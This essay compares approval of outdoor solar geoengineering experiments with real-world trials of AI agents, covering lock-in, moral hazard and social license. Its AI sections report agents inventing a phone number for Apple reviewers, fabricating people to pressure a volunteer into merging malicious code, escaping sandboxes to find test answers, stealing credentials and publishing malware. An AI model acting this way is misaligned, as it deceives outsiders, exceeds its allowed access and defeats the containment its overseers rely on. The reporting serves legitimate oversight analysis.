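# What solar geoengineering field trials teach about approving real-world experiments with AI agents

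## Outdoor cooling experiments and AI agents tried in the real world

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting more sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. It would offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide. Nobody has tried it at a scale that could change the climate. But since about 2008, researchers and a few companies have run or planned a small number of outdoor experiments, and several ended in public disputes over who had the right to allow them.

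AI agents have begun to raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, code or money. Developers and researchers are testing agents with real customers, companies and computer systems, mostly without the kind of approval that geoengineering teams now seek.

### How solar geoengineering would work

Two methods get most of the attention. Stratospheric aerosol injection would use aircraft or balloons to release reflective particles, or a gas such as sulfur dioxide that turns into them, about 20 km up. Particles can stay at that height for a year or more, long enough to spread around the globe. Major volcanic eruptions temporarily cool the planet in the same way. Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean so that the clouds reflect more light. Ships already do something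 similar by accident, since their exhaust leaves bright streaks in the clouds along their routes. Cloud brightening is usually meant to cool one region, such as a stretch of coast or a coral reef.

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, presents these two methods as the atmospheric ones generally considered most feasible and cost-effective, but rates the technology for using them at scale as immature. The particles fall out of the air, so maintaining the cooling would require continued spraying. GAO also lists poorly understood possible harms, including damage to the ozone layer and changes in rain and snowfall, and considers it almost certain that the effects would cross borders.

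The experimental record also includes a less developed idea, seeding clouds that hold both ice and liquid water so that they trap less heat. This isn't strictly SRM, because it reflects no extra sunlight. Specialists group it with SRM methods because it raises similar issues, according to *Outdoor SRM Experiments* (2025), an overview from SRM360, a website about SRM.

### Why researchers want to go outdoors

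Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from computer models and from natural analogues such as volcanic eruptions. Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) point out that the analogues have limited direct bearing on SRM, and that the models' accuracy is hard to judge without real-world observations.

The models are limited partly by scale. A global climate model works in grid boxes many kilometers across, but the cooling depends on what happens to individual particles and droplets, such as whether the particles clump together, how fast they sink, and how a cloud responds to extra salt. Modelers approximate those processes with simplified formulas, which are only as accurate as the measurements behind them. A volcanic eruption supplies some measurements, but scientists have to work out afterwards how much material went up and what the weather was like at the time. In a controlled release,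 they know exactly what they added. Ecologists have long worked this way, raising the carbon dioxide level over a small area to see how plants respond.

Laboratories cannot easily reproduce weeks in the stratosphere or a bank of real fog. *Exploring Climate Cooling*, a £56.8 million program at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes plans for experiments in both settings. One team wants to carry milligrams of limestone, dolomite and corundum into the stratosphere on a solar-powered glider, expose them there for hours to weeks, and bring them back to see how they have aged. Another wants to put a slight electric charge on a patch of fog the size of a tennis court and measure whether it becomes more reflective.

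Daniel Harrison of Southern Cross University, who leads the cloud-brightening trials on the Great Barrier Reef, told SRM360 that "all the desktop work in the world" will not expose the real engineering problems with the equipment. Those emerge once somebody builds a prototype and has to make it robust and safe to operate.

Small trials cannot answer every question, however. On the reef, the hoped-for benefit depends on a series of steps: the sprayer makes particles, the particles change the cloud, the cloud shades the water, the water stays cooler, and the coral bleaches less. The Royal Society's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), a policy briefing from the UK's national academy of sciences, concludes that these steps are too uncertain for such limited trials to show the effect on the reef. Researchers can learn a good deal about nozzles, droplets and plumes from a small test, but almost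 nothing about rainfall on another continent. Studying that would require a larger experiment, and the larger an experiment is, the harder it is to distinguish from actual use.

*Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 kinds of scientifically plausible experiment and sorts them into phases. Near-phase experiments are feasible both technically and under existing regulation. Intermediate-phase experiments are technically feasible but would probably cross regulatory thresholds, and distant-phase experiments would need a comprehensive review and new forms of governance. The paper criticizes legal and political frameworks for often recognizing only "small-scale" and "large-scale" experiments, when many of those with high scientific value fall in between.

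### The outdoor record

In May 2026, SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* listed 14 experiments, including cancelled and planned ones. The table follows that list, and its dates, amounts and outcomes come mainly from SRM360's overview, the Royal Society and, for the four planned experiments, ARIA's September 2026 account. The entry for the company Stardust also draws on Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, the work of a campaign group.

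| Experiment | Year | Place | Method | Amount released | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight through Aerosols | 2008–2010 | Russia | Smoke in the lower atmosphere, to study stratospheric injection | No figure | Completed |
| SPICE | 2010–2012 | UK | Stratospheric injection (balloon and hose) | None; water planned | Cancelled |
| E-PEACE | 2011 | Eastern Pacific | Cloud brightening with smoke from a ship | No figure | Completed |
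| SCoPEx | 2014–2024 | Sweden (planned) | Stratospheric injection | None; a few kg planned | Cancelled |
| Reef Restoration and Adaptation Program | 2020 on | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Marine cloud brightening | Sea-salt spray, no figure | Ongoing |
| CLOUDLAB | 2021 on | Switzerland | Seeding of mixed ice and water clouds | No figure | Ongoing |
| SATAN | 2021–2022 | Southeast England | Stratospheric injection | 400 g of sulfur dioxide | Completed |
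| Make Sunsets | 2022 on | Mexico and elsewhere | Stratospheric injection, sold as "cooling credits" | Small amounts of sulfur dioxide, no total | Ongoing |
| University of Washington | 2024 | Alameda, California | Marine cloud brightening | Sea-salt spray, no figure | Cancelled |
| Stardust | 2024 on (hardware) | Undisclosed | Stratospheric injection | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; releases at about 18 km planned from 2026 |
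| MCB in a Complex World | No date set | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Marine cloud brightening | None yet; seawater spray planned | Planned |
| Natural Materials for SAI | No date set | UK or abroad | Exposure of mineral dust in the stratosphere | None; milligrams go up and come back | Planned |
| BrightSpark | Winter 2027/28 | UK, three possible sites | Electric charge on fog | None | Planned, awaiting approval |
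| REFLECT | 2028 at the earliest | UK | Marine cloud brightening | None yet; seawater in bursts of 5–10 minutes planned | Planned, needs further funding |

Of the 14 outdoor cooling experiments, three have been completed, three were cancelled, three are under way and four are planned. The other is Stardust's, and the company has not disclosed its status. SRM360 listed 13 experiments in November 2025, and this count adds Stardust's.

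Three experiments were completed, but in 18 years nobody on the list has both carried out a scientific release of particles in the stratosphere and published peer-reviewed results from it. The Russian team said it was studying stratospheric injection, but its smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere, and SRM360 sees little resemblance between the two. The E-PEACE scientists were studying how aerosols affect clouds and did not call their work geoengineering. SATAN did reach the stratosphere, but the Royal Society found no peer-reviewed results from it.

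The quantities are also tiny. Volcanoes emit teragrams of sulfur dioxide, and one teragram (a million tonnes) is 2.5 billion times what SATAN released. The Royal Society considers the environmental impact of the experiments so far negligible.

Deciding which experiments to list is partly a matter of judgment. To qualify for the SRM360 tracker, an experiment must take place outdoors, aim to advance or deploy SRM, and concern an approach that could cool the globe by at least 1°C. E-PEACE and CLOUDLAB are listed, though they fit the second condition rather badly. The only ARIA-funded outdoor experiment carried out so far is missing, presumably because of the third condition. In that experiment, a team in northern Canada pumps seawater onto Arctic sea ice in winter to thicken it. A regulator would face the same difficulty, since a rule based on intent would cover a company selling cooling credits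 but not a cloud physicist who released the same particles to study clouds.

### AI agents and the limits of benchmarks

An AI agent is usually a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, click through web pages and move between steps without a person typing each instruction. Developers mostly measure agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Benchmarks play roughly the same role as computer models and laboratory experiments in climate science. They are repeatable, fairly cheap to run and seldom affect anyone outside the test, but they leave out parts of the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that benchmark scores can be too high or too low.

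Benchmark scores are too high partly because of how developers train models. A benchmark task needs an exact specification and an automatic check, which also make it good training material, because developers can have a model attempt the task repeatedly and reward the attempts that pass. Some platforms, such as Harbor, are used for both testing and training. Keeping the test questions out of training helps less if the training questions closely resemble them. Benchmarks also leave out the complications of real work. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, many solutions pass the automatic checks even though the software's maintainers would reject them. Agents have also found answers online and exploited bugs in the tests.

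Benchmark scores can also be too low. An agent that can do a task may still fail it because it gets stuck at a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. A person could solve the CAPTCHA in seconds, but not for hundreds of tasks on every run. Some tasks are also too expensive to repeat a few hundred times to get an average. Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude, the company's model, write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions). The average may also be the wrong measure. Someone who wants early warning of what agents will soon do everywhere needs to know the best an agent can do today with a generous budget and a little help.

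Nobody can tell from a score alone which of these errors is larger. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to supplement benchmarks with tests in which evaluators give an agent one long, real task and study closely what it does.

For its first experiment of this kind, the team gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account, and told it to get a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone into Apple's App Store. The team mainly wanted to see whether the agent could handle certificates, compliance forms, a privacy policy and a review by people outside the team's control. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent check every five minutes whether Apple had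 answered. The team had to make one avoidable intervention, because the agent could not find login details it had already been given. The agent also gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number instead of asking the team for the real one, which the team did not notice until later.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have limits. With only one run or a handful, chance may obscure any difference between two agents. Other teams cannot repeat the test exactly because the internet changes in the meantime. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than anyone can check in full. The comparison with outdoor climate experiments is loose here, because an evaluator who puts an agent on the live internet deliberately gives up much of the control that a scientist keeps when releasing a measured amount of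 salt outdoors.

### What counts as an open-world trial

Kapoor and colleagues call these tests open-world evaluations and define them by five loose criteria:

- Openness: the agent works in a real deployment setting, as opposed to a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside.
- Complexity and length: the task would take a person days or weeks, where a typical benchmark task would take minutes or hours.
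- Number of tasks: there is one task or a small set of them, and no large test suite.
- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle, beyond merely setting up the environment.
- Method of evaluation: the evaluators mainly read the logs in depth and do not rely on a single average score.

Tests qualify based on their overall pattern rather than any single criterion, so some that stayed closed off from the world are included. The paper's ten examples include Carlini's compiler and a livestream in which Claude played *Pokémon Red*. Both ran in sandboxes, but they qualify because each was a single long task with human help along the way and a qualitative assessment at the end.

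This makes sense for people who want to know what agents can do. For deciding who should have a say over a test, openness matters far more than the other four. An open-world trial, as used here, is therefore a test in which an agent can affect people or systems outside the experimenters' control, whether or not anyone intended that. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues' term, it excludes the compiler and the video game but includes accidents. If engineers mistakenly leave a working internet connection in a sandbox, they are running an open-world trial as soon as the agent can reach somebody else's server, even if the task is short and a computer does all the grading.

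Bystanders are people a trial can affect even though they neither run it nor signed up for it. In the App Store experiment, the bystanders were Apple's reviewers, who received a trivial app and a false phone number. In the AI Village, a project that gives several agents goals such as raising money for charity, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and the bystanders were the people they addressed. Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, involved real customers.

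One more breathing app does almost no harm, but Kapoor and colleagues were concerned that spammers could use agents to submit thousands of apps. They chose to warn Apple's security team about the experiment four weeks before they published it. Geoengineering teams have also had to rely on their own judgment. No binding international agreement specifically covers SRM research, and the Royal Society describes how teams and their funders have drawn up their own rules and procedures for small experiments. SATAN's 400 grams had no effect on the climate either, though a working method of cooling the planet would change a great deal. Both cases raise the question of who may approve a small test whose direct effects are probably slight when the thing being tested could affect everyone.

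## The risk of the test and the risk of what it leads to

A trial's research risk is the harm it may do while it runs and through what it leaves behind. Its deployment risk is the harm that full-scale use of the technology may do if the trial leads to it.

Outdoor cooling experiments so far have carried very little risk in themselves. In the 2025 SRM360 podcast episode *SRM Field Experiments*, Daniel Harrison called the environmental risk of spraying seawater over the Great Barrier Reef negligible and said an accident with the ship or an aircraft was the greater danger. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) notes that an experiment releasing about 1 kg of aerosols would emit far less than a plane flight.

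Deploying SRM is much riskier than testing it. It could damage the ozone layer and disrupt rainfall. If SRM were holding temperatures down while greenhouse gas levels stayed high, stopping it abruptly could also cause 1–2°C of warming within a couple of decades, according to the University of Exeter. Researchers call this termination shock.

People may oppose a trial solely because of the deployment risk. In 2021 the SCoPEx team, which hoped eventually to release a few kilograms of particles, called off an equipment test in northern Sweden after the Saami Council objected. Åsa Larsson Blind, then the council's vice president, said later that the experiment was very limited and that she had not understood it to threaten the local environment. The council objected because the test was part of developing solar geoengineering, which it did not consider the right way to deal with climate change.

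The law offers little help to someone with that objection. *Reflecting Sunlight*, a 2021 report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, found that the existing US laws that might apply to such research cover only its physical impacts. A permit therefore settles whether the balloon is safe to fly without addressing whether anyone should be working toward a world that uses the technology.

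### The case for approving a harmless test

Many researchers think that the permit is enough. David Keith of the University of Chicago, one of SCoPEx's scientific leads, told SRM360 that checks on outdoor experiments should depend on environmental risk and have little to do with the subject of the research. Other outdoor experiments that alter the environment, he noted, already go ahead under regulation. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, reach much the same conclusion and add that blocking research has dangers of its own. With its steps written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

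1. The trial would do almost no physical harm.
2. Its results would help people decide later whether to use the technology.
3. Approving the trial does not approve use. That is a separate decision, and the people who make it will heed the results.
4. The trial would not make anything else worse in the meantime, for example by weakening efforts to cut emissions.
5. Regulators should approve a trial if its likely benefits outweigh its likely harms.

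It follows that regulators should approve the trial.

Few scientists dispute that experiments of the present size are physically harmless, but there is more disagreement about whether the results are useful. Two climate scientists, Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, complained in the *Guardian* in 2025 that ARIA had made no case that its field trials could answer the important questions about sustained, global use. O’Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, accept that small experiments leave most of the large uncertainties unresolved. But a trial can correct one component of a climate model, and models are the best tool available for studying something like the monsoon. The benefit is therefore real but indirect, and it depends on modelers using the new data.

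Bodansky and Parker also consider the risk of refusing a harmless trial. Without research, a government in the middle of a climate disaster might decide to use an untested technology because it looked like the only option left.

The two main objections concern the other claims. One is that lock-in will tie the later decision about use to the research. The other is that research weakens the effort to cut emissions even if nobody uses the technology.

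### Lock-in

Lock-in is the tendency of research to make later use more likely, even if the results are bad. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, describes a society as locked in to a technology when it keeps the technology mainly because giving it up would cost too much, and no longer because of the technology's own advantages. She identifies four mechanisms that could produce this in solar geoengineering:

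- Economies of scale: starting a research program is expensive, and once one is running, better alternatives find it harder to get money.
- Learning effects: the program that has been going longest has had the most chances to improve, which makes rivals look weak.
- Adaptive expectations: people get used to whatever exists, and children who grow up with it may not miss what it replaced.
- Coordination effects: each country with a program gives other countries a reason to speed up their own, as in the nuclear arms race.

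Solar geoengineering also poses a difficulty peculiar to it. McKinnon argues that at some point researchers can field-test global cooling only by cooling the globe. They would then be using the technology in order to study it, and termination shock would make it dangerous to stop.

The simplest version of the objection is a slippery slope argument. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, sets out its two premises, that research will lead to deployment and that there are decisive moral reasons not to deploy. He doubts both. Research doesn't always lead to deployment. Only about one in nine drug compounds makes it from research to development, and South Africa built a working nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. On the second premise, he accepts that there are serious moral reasons against deployment, and even decisive reasons against deploying now. But people can't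 know that these reasons will always be decisive without knowing what the effects of deployment would be, and finding that out takes research.

Bodansky and Parker give an example from climate research. In the late 1980s, scientists proposed fertilizing the ocean with iron so that algae would grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the seafloor when they died. Critics made the same predictions about testing this idea as they now make about testing solar geoengineering. More than a dozen field experiments followed. They cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers lost interest. In one later study, fewer than 10% of experts who favored a mix of carbon removal methods wanted it to include iron fertilization.

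Bodansky and Parker's other example is the UK, which funded three research projects on solar geoengineering after 2009, let them end in 2014 and, as of 2021, had not renewed them. They took this as evidence that research does not create a slippery slope. Since then, ARIA has begun its program, and the Royal Society now places the UK at the forefront of SRM research, so the UK is no longer an example of a country that looked into the technology and lost interest. The new work is still research rather than deployment, however, and the warming of the past decade may explain it better than any momentum from the old projects.

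These examples show only that research need not lead to use. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, thinks this misses the more reasonable worry, which is that the people who eventually decide on deployment will be insensitive to good reasons against it, because by then institutes, careers and sunk costs will favor going ahead. This worry doesn't assume that deployment is inevitable, which hardly anyone should claim. In Andow's precautionary version of the argument, a credible threat that a research program would generate this kind of momentum and end in catastrophe calls for precautions, which may include not starting the program until effective regulation exists.

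The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, reported in 2022 that there was "low agreement" on whether research and outdoor experiments would create a slippery slope. Andow argues that the panel should have assessed whether the threat was credible, which requires less evidence. He does not claim that it is credible, which would depend on the kind of research.

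The lack of a regulator also weakens the comparison with drugs. As Callies himself points out, some compounds never reach development because a regulator judges them unsafe. Solar geoengineering research had no such regulator in 2019. Callies suggested several safeguards, including a second research team to find flaws in the first team's work, and reported that none was in use.

Despite the mechanisms she describes, McKinnon supports continuous oversight rather than a moratorium. The overseers would look for signs of lock-in and have the power to slow a program or shut it down cheaply. She wants this oversight in place before large experiments begin, because early choices shape a technology more than later ones do. She thinks leaving it out would be wrong even if everything turned out well, just as driving drunk is reckless even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone.

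The mechanisms of lock-in are familiar from other technologies, but nobody has measured how much a small outdoor test contributes to them in solar geoengineering. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, says that how such a slide would occur is understudied. McKinnon also treats this as an empirical question that is far from settled. A reviewer can't reliably estimate the risk, but a few cases of abandoned research don't justify treating it as zero.

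### Does research weaken efforts to cut emissions?

Economists call it moral hazard when insurance makes people careless. A homeowner with fire insurance may spend less on preventing fires, because the insurer would bear most of the loss. Solar geoengineering raises a similar worry, that people may put less effort into cutting emissions if they believe scientists are working on a backup. That would be a serious mistake, because solar geoengineering could not replace those cuts.

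Researchers have tested this mainly by telling people about SRM and seeing how they react. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports one of the more careful experiments, with 2,284 participants in the United States. The recruitment notice did not mention climate change, so people with strong views had no special reason to sign up or to exaggerate their answers. Everyone read three short texts, two of them on unrelated subjects. The third described SRM for one group, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for another, and something other than climate for the rest. Including the emissions group made it possible to separate the effect of SRM from the effect of thinking about the climate at all.

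Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click through to climate petitions. They also rated their support for a carbon tax and their intentions to reduce their own emissions. Reading about SRM had no significant effect on any of these measures. After a further test, the researchers concluded that the data ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

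Earlier findings were mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo review a 2019 study that found reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and a 2021 study that found it increased support for a carbon tax. Larger and later experiments mostly point to no effect. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, used messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and found little change in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report the result given in their title, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*.

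The word "balanced" matters because one study, described in SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, did find reduced support for emission cuts when SRM was presented as a "great solution" that needed little else. Researchers can avoid that framing, but companies that sell fossil fuels or cooling have less reason to avoid it.

A bigger gap is that almost all the evidence concerns members of the public, who do not set emissions policy. A finance ministry that wants to postpone an expensive target is in a different position from somebody reading a paragraph online. One laboratory game hints that moral hazard could still arise through policymakers' expectations of the public. The participants who played citizens showed no moral hazard, but those who played policymakers somewhat expected them to. Bodansky and Parker respond by citing the UK again. Its emissions fell by more than 30% between 2009 and 2021,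 and it adopted a legally binding net zero target in 2019. They concede that nobody knows what the UK would have done if it had never looked at solar geoengineering.

This objection is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion and unresolved for governments and industry. Even if the idea of a backup does tempt governments, they can already read about it in reports from national academies, so one more small balloon trial would add little to the temptation. The National Academies saw more danger in a whole research program, which opponents of climate policy could use to justify undermining emission cuts. Their report still judged small outdoor experiments acceptable under proper oversight.

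### Is this experiment worth doing?

O'Loughlin and Visioni, a philosopher and a climate scientist, ask which outdoor solar geoengineering experiments should go ahead, setting aside whether anyone should study the subject at all. They propose four criteria: the design should survive strict peer review, the experiment should be safe, the results should be useful, and the researchers should be open about their purpose and involve the communities concerned.

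To judge usefulness, they borrow a management tool called a risk register. They chart each uncertainty about the technology by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how bad the consequences of being wrong would be. An experiment is useful if it could shrink an uncertainty that ranks high on both counts and if modelers would use the result.

A harmless experiment can still fail this standard. One of O'Loughlin and Visioni's hypothetical experiments would seed marine clouds from above to imitate what happens when particles sink out of the stratosphere. The result might change estimates of how much sulfate a given amount of cooling needs. But it would tell scientists little about the overall outcome, and they could learn some of the same things by watching small volcanic eruptions. Judging by the register alone, O'Loughlin and Visioni would not pursue it.

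Another hypothetical experiment would release 1,000 kg of sulfur dioxide over the polar region using three setups. They consider it safe because an Icelandic eruption in 2014 released more than a hundred times as much within hours, though lower in the atmosphere. They also suppose that the experiment would settle an important question about how the gas spreads behind an aircraft. It is therefore both safe and useful on their account, but it is also the experiment most likely to look like a rehearsal for deployment.

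Their treatment of lock-in is less convincing. They distinguish scientific experiments, which reduce uncertainty in climate models, from feasibility tests, such as finding out how high a plane can fly with its load. They suggest that lock-in is mainly a problem for feasibility tests, but admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Testing whether a nozzle can make droplets of a certain size is engineering, but if it can't, modelers have to change the droplets in their simulations. Their own 1,000 kg release would provide both kinds of knowledge. They also hope that openness about intent will reassure people that an experiment is not a step toward deployment. But a scientist's intentions don't bind others who use the results, which was the other half of Pierrehumbert and Mann's complaint.

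O'Loughlin and Visioni state clearly that the four criteria assume that providing a scientific basis for future decisions about deployment is a worthwhile mission. Larsson Blind objected to that mission, so even a perfect score on all four criteria would not answer the objection.

### What a trial is worth if people may ignore it

A made-up example shows how much depends on whether the eventual decision-makers heed a bad result. Suppose a technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Using it brings a benefit of 30 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is harmful. A trial reveals with certainty whether the technology is harmful, and running the trial brings a loss of 1, including any harm it does.

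Using the technology without a trial is worth

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 = 24 − 40 = −16.

That is worse than doing nothing, so a sensible government refuses, and ends up with 0. With a trial it can use the technology if the result is good and drop it if the result is bad. This is worth

0.8 × 30 − 1 = 23.

Now add lock-in. Let q be the probability that the government goes ahead in spite of a bad result. In the 0.2 of cases where the technology is harmful, it then suffers the loss of 200 with probability q. The trial is worth

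23 − 0.2 × 200 × q = 23 − 40q.

The trial's value is positive only while q is below 23/40, or 0.575. The trial is worth 3 if a government would ignore bad news half the time, but −5 if it would do so 70% of the time, in which case everyone would have been better off without the trial.

The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. It also assumes that nobody uses the technology without a trial, that a good result always leads to use, that the trial's result is never wrong, and that research has no effect on emission cuts. The table shows how the cutoff moves when one number or assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

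| Change | Trial is worthwhile while q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.575 |
| The trial costs nothing | 0.60 |
| The trial costs 10 | 0.35 |
| Harmful use costs 400 | 0.29 |
| The probability of harm is 0.5 | 0.14 |
| The trial misses one in five harmful technologies | 0.47 |
| Research weakens emission cuts, at a cost of 5 | 0.45 |
| Without a trial, there is a 50% chance that someone uses the technology anyway | 0.78 |

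The last row shows Bodansky and Parker's point about panic. A trial is more useful if people may otherwise use the technology untested, because it can prevent some of those mistakes. The row about missed harms shows that a trial is less useful when it misses more of them. For geoengineering, the miss rate is probably far higher than one in five, since a small release reveals almost nothing about rainfall or termination shock. In this example, a trial that misses more than 57.5% of harmful technologies isn't worth running, even if the government never ignores a bad result.

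The assumption about refusing use also matters. If the probability of harm were 0.1, using the technology untested would be worth 7, so a government that chose by expected value would use it without a trial. The value of a trial would then come from stopping harmful use, and the trial would be worth running as long as q was below 0.95.

None of these figures is an estimate for solar geoengineering, and nobody knows q. But the example shows that the argument for harmless tests leaves out q, which can reverse the answer. Cutting the trial's harm from 1 to 0 raises the cutoff only from 0.575 to 0.60. A regulator who checks the physical safety of a tiny experiment is therefore checking something that barely affects the answer, while nobody is responsible for q. This is a reason to take McKinnon's shutdown powers seriously, because they are meant to lower q.

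If the trial itself can do serious damage, it may not be worth running even if q is zero. In this example, that is true when the damage is valued at 24 or more.

### When the test is riskier than the product

In solar geoengineering, the harm depends largely on the amount released, so a small trial is far safer than full-scale use. With AI agents, a trial can be more dangerous than full-scale use, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in July 2026.

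AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of hacking ability. The institute ran seven models through 122 attempts at a security challenge on simulated networks to compare a new test range with an older one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the most the models could do, it also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests.

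In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

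AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the alertness of people outside the institute who had not been told about the trial.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone either. AISI believes they did so to finish the task. In some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI's most useful admission in the report is that it had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

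On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog (2026) that the models were looking for the solutions to the test they were taking. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents, spanning six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

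Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, the models did have access. In one incident the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. In the third it broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything.

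| | AISI | Anthropic, July review | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 122 | 141,006 | No figure |
| Runs with unauthorized actions | 10 | 6 | No figure |
| How agents reached the internet | Testers allowed it | Testers left it open by mistake | Agents broke out |
| Effect on outsiders | No harm found | Break-ins at three organizations | Break-in at Hugging Face |

The rates, about 8% for AISI and 0.004% for Anthropic, are not comparable. All of AISI's agents had an open connection and a hard task, and most of the incidents came from one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's total covers every run in which the company thought a connection was possible, and it was incomplete. In August the company found more transcripts with internet access and a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

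Anthropic had also run its models without the safeguards that come with its products. The company wrote that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, and that the product safeguards would have blocked what the models did. Its September follow-up tested the second claim and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have stopped all three July incidents. A separate filter in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of them.

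So a test can be riskier than the product when it removes the product's safeguards. This comparison holds for one agent doing one task. Releasing a model is not necessarily safer overall, because a released model has a vast number of users, some of whom will try to get around the filters to break into things. Testers turn the filters off to learn what would happen if someone got around them. With the filters on, they would be testing the filters along with the model and could miss an ability that matters.

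Without the filters, safety depends on keeping the agent away from everyone else. AISI had chosen not to do this, and Anthropic mistakenly thought it had done so. A balloon carrying a few kilograms of chalk can do only limited damage even if the researchers make a mistake, but keeping an experiment to six runs, or to 122, doesn't limit what an agent with an internet connection can reach.

The first step in the case for harmless tests therefore needs separate proof for agents, and that proof goes out of date. Releasing 400 grams of sulfur dioxide carries much the same research risk every year. An agent evaluation can become more dangerous with a new model, even if the task, network and rules stay the same, which is roughly what happened at AISI. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

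The risk can also go down. When Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that behavior in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. But the gap is wide enough that an approval based on one model is little guide to the risk of using the next, even if nothing else in the test has changed.

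## Social license: whose acceptance a trial needs

Measuring a trial's risks does not determine who should decide whether to accept them. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped an outdoor spraying experiment that the city's experts had found safe, largely because nobody had told the city about it. The experiment lacked social license. A project has social license when the people it affects continue to accept it, which is separate from having legal permission.

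### A license that nobody issues

The phrase "social license" comes from mining. Most accounts credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in 1997. The year before, waste from a copper mine that Placer Dome partly owned had poured into a river in the Philippines. Mining companies were learning that a mine's neighbors could block the road to it even when the government had issued a permit.

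Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants who worked on measuring social license, described several levels of it in the *SME Mining Engineering Handbook* (2011). At the lowest level, people reject the project. Above that they tolerate it, then approve of it, and at the highest level they regard it as partly their own. A company can fall to a lower level at any time, regardless of what its permits allow.

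A trial can have legal permission, informed consent and a favorable poll and still lack social license, which is the acceptance of the people who live next to it. People often confuse these kinds of agreement. Legal permission comes from an authority, which can say exactly what it has allowed and for how long. Informed consent comes from an individual, who has to know what the researchers will do and be free to withdraw. A poll records what a sample of people think of an idea, often one they have only just heard of.

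The concept has plenty of critics. Since nobody can formally grant a social license, there is no document to inspect and nobody to appeal to. A company can claim to have one, its opponents can deny it, and neither side can prove the other wrong. "The community" is also undefined, so a company can define it to include only the people who like the company. John Owen and Deanna Kemp argue in *Social licence and mining* (2013) that the mining industry has used the idea mostly to reduce open opposition, and much less to find out what local people want from a mine. When the goal is to reduce opposition, public meetings can become a way of manufacturing assent.

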